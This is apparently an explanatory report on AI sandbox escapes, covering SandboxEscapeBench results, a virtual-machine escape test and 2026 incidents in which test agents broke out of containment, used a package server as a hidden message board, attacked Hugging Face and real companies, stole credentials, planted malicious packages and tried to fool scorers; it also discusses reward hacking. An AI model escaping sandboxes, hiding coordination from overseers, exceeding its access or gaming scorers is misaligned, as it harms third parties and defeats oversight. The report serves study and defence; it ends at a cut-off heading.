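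- Four tasks involve orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. In one of them, an account has more permissions than it needs.
- Eight involve the container runtime and its settings. Some containers have excessive privileges or an exposed control socket, and others run an old version of runc with a published flaw.
- Six involve the kernel, and most of these contain a published flaw.

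A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional with experience of container escapes would need to complete it. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for a task never differed by more than two levels.

The prompt tells the model that it is helping an ethical security company, that it is inside a container, and that it should try to get out, but doesn't reveal the weakness. The model usually has administrator rights in the container and can reach the internet, but has no search tool. Each model gets five attempts at every task, or 90 in total. In the first round, an attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

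While the researchers were building the benchmark, models found four unintended ways out of the sandbox. Two used the virtual machine's default login details, which are public. The other two used a kernel flaw other than the planted one. The researchers turned off password logins, replaced the default keys, and removed the kernel features and privileges that the other two routes relied on. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* concludes that such gaps appear easily, even when a sandbox's designers are thinking about security.

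### The first results

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their attempts. They succeeded every time at levels 1 and 2 and 40% of the time at level 3. Marchand and colleagues report no successes at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping in 18% of attempts and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. According to AISI, every successful escape used a weakness that was already public.

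The results at the two lowest levels matter most for ordinary users, because the tasks at those levels resemble mistakes people make in developer tools and hastily built test systems. A container with an exposed Docker socket does almost nothing to stop a capable agent that tries to escape. An operator can fix this by correcting the container's settings, without switching to another kind of sandbox.

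Marchand and colleagues also told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. When the models had used fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both a lot, so finding the weakness seems to take much of the early effort. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

### The updated results

Within two months, the researchers tested several newer models, this time with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once.

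| Difficulty | Tasks | Expert's estimated time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Level 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| Level 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Level 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
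| All attempts | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |
| Token limit | | | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million |

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, which estimates how likely a single attempt is to work. Mythos Preview scored 84% by this measure, not 100%. The share of tasks solved at least once is more relevant to an operator who runs an agent thousands of times, because one escape may be enough to do harm.

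Confusing the share of attempts that succeed with the share of tasks solved at least once can make progress look faster than it was. Marchand and colleagues give three overall figures for Opus 4.5: 49%, 52% and 56%. Their detailed results suggest why these differ. Opus 4.5 escaped 44 times, which is 49% of the 90 planned attempts and 52% of the 84 they appear to have counted, since errors interrupted some attempts. It solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%. They describe the 56% as a share of attempts and compare it with Mythos Preview's 100%, but it is probably the share of tasks. The consistent comparisons between the two models are 52% with 84% for attempts, or 56% with 100% for tasks.

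The researchers' account of level 5 is also inconsistent. The text reports no successes for the first group of models, but the table shows that Opus 4.5 solved one kernel task twice. During development, Opus 4.5 had solved the same task through a flaw other than the planted one. The researchers may have discounted the two successes for that reason, though they don't say so.

Even in the consistent comparisons, Mythos Preview was both a stronger model and able to use 40 times as many tokens. Scores jumped in less than five months, from the release of Opus 4.5 to the announcement of Mythos Preview, but the headline figures do not show how much of the jump came from the larger token budget.

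### Why a failure on a small budget proves little

An agent with more tokens can try more ideas, test them and recover from mistakes. On SandboxEscapeBench, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, at least until a model nears 100%, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a little over four and a half doublings, each adding about five points.

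The pattern is an average over many tasks and may not hold for a single weakness. In some SandboxEscapeBench tasks, the successful attempts all used similar numbers of tokens, so the model may have needed a minimum amount of work to succeed. A test that stops below that minimum will record only failures. In other tasks, successful attempts ranged from short to very long, so several short attempts might work better than one long one.

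AISI has found the same effect in its wider cyber tests. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, so testing with a limit that was adequate for last year's models can badly underestimate what this year's can do.

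Small samples add to the uncertainty. Marchand and colleagues calculate that if a model fails all five attempts at a task, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends up to 43%. After 15 failures in 15 attempts, it still extends up to 20%. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one escape. Many attempts in the first round cost about a dollar each, so an attacker could afford many retries.

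A model's failure to escape is stronger evidence that it can't once larger budgets stop raising the success rate. AISI is trying to work out how large the budget has to be for that. Until that is known, a score of zero shows only that the model did not escape under the conditions of that test, and it is not reliable evidence for an operator whose agents run longer or retry more often.

### Refusals and crashes

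A model can also score badly for reasons other than a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but the records of its attempts point to refusals and early stopping instead. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first reply. It used language that sounded like a refusal in about 46% of all attempts, often asking for proof of authorisation. It also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, whereas Opus 4.5 never gave up early.

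The prompt was not specially designed to overcome refusals, so GPT-5.2's score may understate what it can do. A refusal reduces the risk while it lasts, but it is not evidence of how strong the sandbox is. A different prompt, or a version of the model with fewer safeguards, could produce a higher score without any increase in skill.

The newer models rarely refused at the start, but they often crashed the sandbox while trying to escape it. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended this way, as did 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. The researchers identified crashes in 75 of the newer models' failed attempts. In 18 of these, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, and in the rest, the container or the software managing it failed. Much of GPT-5.5's refusing and wrong guessing came after such a crash, when it could no longer do anything useful.

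Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because a real crash would attract attention and stop the agent. This is reasonable for a test of escape, but a crash isn't evidence that the boundary was strong. Seven of Mythos Preview's 14 crashes came in the two level 4 tasks, which is why it scored lower there than at level 5. Crashes also largely explain why success on the harder tasks stopped rising at very large budgets, so the plateau may not mark the limit of the models' ability.

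### What SandboxEscapeBench leaves out

The researchers built a weakness with a known solution into every task. A carefully configured, fully updated container should have none of these weaknesses. The scores therefore measure how well a model finds and uses known kinds of weakness, not how often it would escape from a well-maintained container. Published attacks on these flaws may also be in a model's training data. In one of the unintended escapes, the model recalled the location of a publicly known login key. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

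During the test, nobody watches the container, raises an alarm or stops an agent that behaves suspiciously, so the agent has no need to hide. Many of these attempts might end early in a monitored system.

Other simplifications could make the scores too low. The agent has a basic harness with no web search, no memory between attempts and no specialised tools. A determined attacker could add all three.

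The benchmark also excludes attacks on the hypervisor and hardware, and attempts to persuade the people running the system. Mythos Preview's results are a good reason not to rely on a container with unpatched flaws, but they do not measure how well a virtual machine would contain the model.

### Escaping from a virtual machine

The best public evidence on that question comes from a single researcher. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) gives the details of the August test of GPT 5.6-Cyber, which used a virtual machine on the researcher's own Linux computer. The machine used QEMU, a program that supplies virtual devices, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. The agent's goal was to read a file on the host. It had three rounds:

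1. The host's kernel had a recently published flaw. No attack on it was publicly available, so the agent wrote one, which crashed the host instead of reaching the file. The researcher then installed the latest kernel update for that version of Linux.
2. The library that gave the virtual machine its network connection had a published flaw that the Linux distribution had not fixed, and a second bug whose repair nobody had labelled as a security fix. The agent combined them and escaped. The researcher replaced the library and QEMU with the newest versions and left out the features that the virtual machine didn't need.
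3. The agent escaped again by combining three zero-days with a kernel flaw that Linux's developers had fixed but the distribution had not. The weaknesses were in QEMU, the network library and KVM. By the time the article appeared, the developers had fixed the KVM flaws in the main version of Linux, and the flaws in QEMU and the library had been reported to them.

Trail of Bits counts all three rounds as escapes, but the first would be a failure under the rules of SandboxEscapeBench. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch with little guidance, and the researcher mainly restarted the computer when it froze.

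The third round is the most important because updates alone would not have prevented it. The agent found new flaws, even though the researcher had already removed unnecessary features from the virtual machine. In the other two rounds, it used flaws that were already public, as the models in SandboxEscapeBench did.

The agent also tried to escape from a Firecracker microVM. It froze the host by exploiting kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. This fits the view that a sandbox with fewer virtual devices is harder to attack. But this was only one trial, and the researcher thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time.

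The experiment shows that such an escape is possible but not how often it would happen. The researcher used one computer with an older version of Linux and had turned off the kernel's protections against certain processor flaws. The agent tried to exploit those flaws but found the method too unreliable. The harness ran on the host and sent commands into the virtual machine, so the agent could in principle have cheated by reading the file directly. The researcher accepted this risk because the final attack could be checked for cheating.

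Anthropic had reported related abilities in April. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* quotes the company's security researchers as saying they had nearly a dozen cases of Mythos Preview combining two to four flaws into a working attack on the Linux kernel. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* adds that the model found a guest-to-host memory flaw in a commercially used hypervisor. Finding such a flaw is only a step towards a working escape.

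### What other cyber tests reveal about containment

Many more models have been tested on general hacking skill than on sandbox escape. Some of the hacking tests are much more relevant to containment than others.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It includes 898 real flaws, 193 of them in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. In the kernel tasks, the agent's code runs as a restricted process inside a virtual machine, and the agent has to take control of that machine's kernel to read a protected file. An agent in an ordinary container would need much the same skill to attack the host's kernel.

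With a two-hour limit and standard defences turned off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks overall and GPT-5.5 solved 120. But GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to its performance on kernel tasks. No other model solved more than one of these. With standard defences turned on, models solved substantially fewer tasks across the benchmark, but they still solved some.

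ExploitGym is easier than a real escape in that the agent doesn't have to find the flaw. It is harder than SandboxEscapeBench in that a second AI agent reviews each success and rejects it if the first agent copied a published attack or used a flaw other than the assigned one. Success on about a tenth of the kernel tasks under these conditions suggests that a container whose kernel has a known, unpatched flaw is at risk even if nobody has published an attack.

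AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, test containment less directly. The range "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

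A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later one was much stronger. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model produced it.

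In these ranges the agent starts with network access, so the scores are more informative about what it could do after escaping a sandbox, or if someone left a network connection open by mistake. They don't show whether it could escape. Such a mistake is much more dangerous if the agent can take over a poorly defended company network, however strong the virtual machine around its code. Like SandboxEscapeBench, the ranges have no active defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

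In one test under more realistic conditions, AISI had several frontier models probe a staging copy of its own cloud systems, which had the same defences and detection tools as the live version. Every model found problems worth fixing. Finding a problem is easier than completing an attack undetected, but nobody had planted these weaknesses for the test.

Cheating makes some cyber scores harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs. If evaluators count such a run as a success, the score overstates the skill the task was meant to measure. Evaluators can still learn about containment from these shortcuts, because an agent escaping a real sandbox can use any route that works.

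## What went wrong when sandboxes failed in 2026?

Most sandbox failures in 2026 were failures of network control. Agents got out through a shared package server, connections a testing company had left open, or a gap in the filtering of name lookups. Only the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, clearly depended on new software flaws. In most of these cases, the evaluators had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability, which left the sandbox as the main protection.

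### OpenAI's test environment

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

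Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network separately. The containers could not contact public package registries. They instead installed software from a package server that OpenAI hosted, running JFrog's Artifactory. Some jobs could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

Many guides recommend this package-mirror arrangement, and it kept the containers off the open internet. But all the containers depended on one server that could fetch material from outside, and many logged in to it with the same credential.

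### Warnings from May to early July

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that relied on online documents it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, which failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the shared credential let them write to the server.

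By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

A month later, on 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took over the Artifactory server. They used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential, and then ran commands on the server. The next day, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

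It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence of administrator access only after the outage. They took the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. They also removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

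These repairs closed the route that the responders had found, but Artifactory still connected the containers to the outside. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response, who could have kept the evaluations switched off, did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But one OpenAI team had seen the board in May, and the company's responders had described it correctly on 27 June.

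### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. By the evening of 8 July they had also built a new message board, using only the access that let them install packages.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator access to the virtual machine that held their container. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it as intended. But the controls did not stop indirect connections, and the agent got out through Artifactory using a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just dealt with.

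Over the next few days, the agents collected credentials that people had exposed online, including 14 for Hugging Face accounts. On 11 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get secrets from its production servers and then run commands on them. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, taken credentials for several internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets.

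The agents ran part of the attack from a third party's sandbox at Modal, a cloud company, where a customer had published an application that let anyone run code without a password. Modal told OpenAI that its own "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The sandbox protected Modal, but its open network connection made it easy to attack Hugging Face from there.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best outside account of the agents' activity in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR. They estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. These were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but the board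 made them far more dangerous because any agent could use a credential or technique that another had found.

These figures are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they admit these agents were often unreliable. They also did not examine OpenAI's response to the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI and the investigators disagree about what the agents in the incident were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

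### Detection, and a separate escape through the kernel

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether any OpenAI data was affected. Neither company had yet connected the attack with OpenAI's tests.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Within three hours of the alert, they had read 956 secrets from a credential store. At 15:59, they broke out of an Artifactory container and took control of its host through a publicly known Linux kernel flaw still present on that machine. Agents in another run found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server and used it to regain administrator access. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half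 hours after the alert.

This kernel escape came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion and played no part in it. The investigation began with the alert about the Artifactory accounts, almost four hours before the kernel escape. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which linked the two cases. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

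### Which failures mattered most

The shared service was the most important technical failure in the attack on Hugging Face. A stronger boundary around each container would not have closed the route through Artifactory, because the containers had permission to use it. Separate credentials would have made the June takeover harder and the first message board less useful. But new jobs no longer had the shared credential after 6 July, and the agents still got out. An updated kernel could have blocked the host escape of 19 July without affecting what happened to Hugging Face.

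The failure to escalate was at least as serious as any of these. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June and kept its cyber evaluations off until it understood the message board, the July attack could not have happened as it did. Even with the same sandbox, this would have required only a rule that such an alert stops the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has since removed Artifactory from this research environment and moved the work there into microVMs.

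### The tasks that no model had solved

Many of the agents involved may have had no legitimate way to finish their tasks. ExploitGym had cautioned that some of its tasks might be impossible, since a real flaw can't always be turned into a working attack. OpenAI checked its own records and found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

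This does not prove that all 198 are impossible, and some may just be very hard. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when it let them reason for longer, and an agent stuck on an unsolved task is likely to use more of its allowance. Still, the May incidents began the same way, with tasks that depended on files the agents could not reach. Anthropic requires evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable, which is meant to prevent this.

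### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic found three break-ins among its 141,006 evaluation runs. In all three, Claude was able to get online without a new flaw because Irregular, the evaluation partner, had left the test environments connected to the internet.

Anthropic's July account and its later alignment assessment describe the damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real one, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. It also deleted records.
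- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to enter that company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's application, then stopped after recognising that the company was real.

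The three models reached the internet by different routes, some less obvious than others. Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model went through its target machines, which were connected. An operator who had checked only whether the agent's own container could open a web page might have missed the last two.

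Anthropic was very slow to detect these break-ins. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until 24 July, one day after it started looking. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's own files. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases of similar severity.

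In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It has since put more blame on the models' reasoning, but still believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended.

### Other tests run by Irregular

Irregular's test environments were also involved in incidents at three other developers. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by its testing partner gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) notes that Meta did not identify the company. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said the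 model had also changed the company's internal systems.

The other two cases come from *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), a running list of such incidents. In an OpenAI test, the invented name of a target again matched a real website, and the model attacked that site. In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google had known about the incidents since July but confirmed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It said it had not considered them worth disclosing because they caused no harm.

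The public accounts don't establish whether a single faulty setting caused all these cases, but they show the risk of relying on an outside company's word that a test is offline. Four developers used the same supplier, and if any one of them had checked for internet access before its tests began, it could have alerted the other three.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's agents used internet access that the institute had deliberately turned on, and did not escape a sandbox. AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

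Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. AISI says the actions mostly belonged to one sustained line of activity. The runs were separate inside AISI's systems, but later agents used the public internet to find and reuse accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub.

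In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because someone was vigilant.

Nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself, and the unsanctioned activity began three days before AISI's general security system detected unusual data leaving the network on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of that alert. Some of the task instructions were also faulty and led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

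AISI said it had left the connection open because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

### Misuse of permitted web access

Some of OpenAI's agents caused trouble during training through web access they were supposed to have. Agents practising web research discovered they could edit public wikis, and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI knew about this for weeks before it became public. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases.

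OpenAI disclosed in September that agents searching US federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found keys for a Department of Education data service but gathered only public information. In another case, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, according to *New York Times* reporting that Willison quotes.

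None of this required breaking a boundary, because many websites let visitors post or submit things as well as read them.

### OpenAI's escape in September

On 20 September, another internal OpenAI model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in DNS filtering, which restricts domain name lookups. Docker Sandboxes previously had a weakness in the same layer.

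Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept going for another two and a half hours. In June, people had received a warning and decided to let the run continue. Faster detection helped little in either case because warnings did not reliably stop the run.

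OpenAI paused training of its latest models later that week. It had already paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The security improvements that followed the first incident had proved insufficient, according to Kahn (2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The announcement of the second pause came within hours of the disclosure about government websites, so news reports sometimes connect the pause with those incidents. But according to TechSpot, OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the escape of 20 September.

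### The main incidents compared

The times in the table run from the first known breach or unsanctioned action to the point at which the organisation noticed it.

| Incident | Boundary intended | What failed | New flaw needed to get out? | Time to detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Containers with no direct internet access | Shared package server; earlier alerts did not keep the tests stopped | Yes, in the package server | 11 days to the alert, and another day to link it to Hugging Face | Production servers controlled; credentials, private code and data taken |
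| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Container kept apart from its host | Unpatched kernel; keys left behind by earlier agents | No, the kernel flaw was public | Same day | Host and cluster controlled; 956 secrets read |
| Anthropic, four incidents from January | Simulated network with no internet access | Partner's environment left online | No | Up to about seven months | Real organisations breached; data taken and records deleted; malware ran on 15 systems |
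| Meta, disclosed in August | Test with no internet access | Partner's environment left online | No | Not given | One company breached, with changes to its systems reported |
| Google, May | Attacks on simulated targets only | Agent could reach real companies | None reported | Google knew by July | Three companies' systems entered; Google says no harm |
| AISI, July | Virtual machines, with internet access allowed | No live monitoring or limits on use of the internet | No, nothing escaped | Three days | Attempts on real people and projects; no resulting harm found |
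| OpenAI, 20 September | Restricted training environment | Name-lookup filtering, then automatic shutdown | None reported | 15 minutes, but the run continued for two and a half hours | Model reached the internet; OpenAI paused training |

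## Is a strong sandbox enough, or does the model's behaviour matter too?

Better sandboxing would have prevented most of the 2026 incidents, but the model's behaviour matters too. Agents have found new flaws in their sandboxes, and many need access that they could misuse without escaping. An agent's behaviour affects how often it tests a boundary and what it does if it gets past one. Tests published in late 2026 suggest that training and clear instructions can change this behaviour substantially, though not reliably enough to replace the sandbox.

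### The case for better engineering

Most of the failures were ordinary. A testing partner left environments online, a server ran with an unpatched kernel, and staff let a run continue after a warning. The news site btw.media argued that Anthropic should base any decision to restart its tests on whether monitoring and controls on network access, identity and scope would keep a model from reaching a real company, rather than on whether the model could recognise one.

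Anthropic's review of its own evaluations gives some support to the view that bad settings cause more trouble than broken isolation. After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach something forbidden outside. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. The monitors may have missed something, as an earlier Anthropic search did.

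Engineering controls are also easier to check. An operator can test a firewall directly, but has no comparable test of what a model will do in a situation nobody has thought of. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

It is hard to secure a sandbox against flaws that nobody knows about. OpenAI could not have patched the zero-days in its package server before someone found them, and Trail of Bits' agent escaped from an up-to-date virtual machine by finding new flaws. Careful engineers can make such an escape harder by removing unneeded features and adding a second layer, but they can't rule it out.

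### The case against relying on one boundary

OpenAI and Anthropic have both concluded that containment is not enough on its own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built its plan around containment, monitoring, incident response and alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. Anthropic blamed its own incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was *motivated reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

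In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model's behaviour limited the damage, but only after it had broken into a real company. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the research model stopped when it identified that it was in a cloud account unconnected with its exercise. By then the sandbox could no longer restrict it, so the model's own restraint was the only remaining protection.

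Anthropic has also run an experiment on how training produces this sort of behaviour. Much of a model's training consists of practice tasks that reward success, and some of these tasks have defects that let the model earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks with such defects. In simulations afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

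This is better evidence of cause than any of the incidents, because Anthropic could compare the model before and after the training. But it was a single experiment, and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic says that flawed training tasks are not the only cause of misbehaviour, but such tasks are common enough to worry about. During a month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its training mix for problems ranging from cheating to broken settings.

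The software around a model can also affect the outcome. The models that attacked Hugging Face ran without the cyber safeguards, automatic review or system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI believes that its production guardrails would have detected that the activity was unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own safeguards. Detection also helps only if it leads to the run being stopped, and the alert of 27 June did not stop the run.

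### Green's warning about worms

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this dispute in September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), where he says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He is scathing about the engineering at OpenAI, which rebuilt its crashed package server in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

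Green also describes a danger that a stronger sandbox around each agent would not remove. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green compares the message board to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A worm made of text needs instructions that take control of an agent, and an agent that passes them on. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, yet they left instructions for one another in a shared package store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green points out that email, Slack or shared documents could carry instructions in the same way between personal assistants that different people run independently.

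OpenAI's alignment researchers have found that prompt injections can copy themselves in this way, though Green knew of none in the wild when he wrote. An operator can close a package store to messages, as OpenAI tried to do. Email is harder to close, because an assistant that can't read or send messages is of little use to most people.

### Access that no sandbox can make harmless

An agent that manages a company's servers needs enough access to change them, which is also enough to break them. Anthropic wrote in May that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, because this made its developers more productive. It said it would have refused outright a year earlier.

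Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with each new ability and permission. It also considers the benefits lost by not using an agent, which grow as agents do work that once took a person or a team. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in emphasizing those benefits. Even so, a server-management agent can't do its job without some dangerous permissions.

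The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a gym reservation agent whose permissions limited which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox controls which resources an agent can reach, so separate rules must control what it may do with them. The Coalition recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition, and allowing an agent that delegates work to pass on only part of its authority.

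Rules of this kind are still external controls, so the example doesn't show that operators must trust the model. But while a rule can confine an agent to the right customer's reservation, it can't ensure that the customer wanted the change. The operator depends on the agent's judgement, or on somebody checking its work, for that.

### How Siren works

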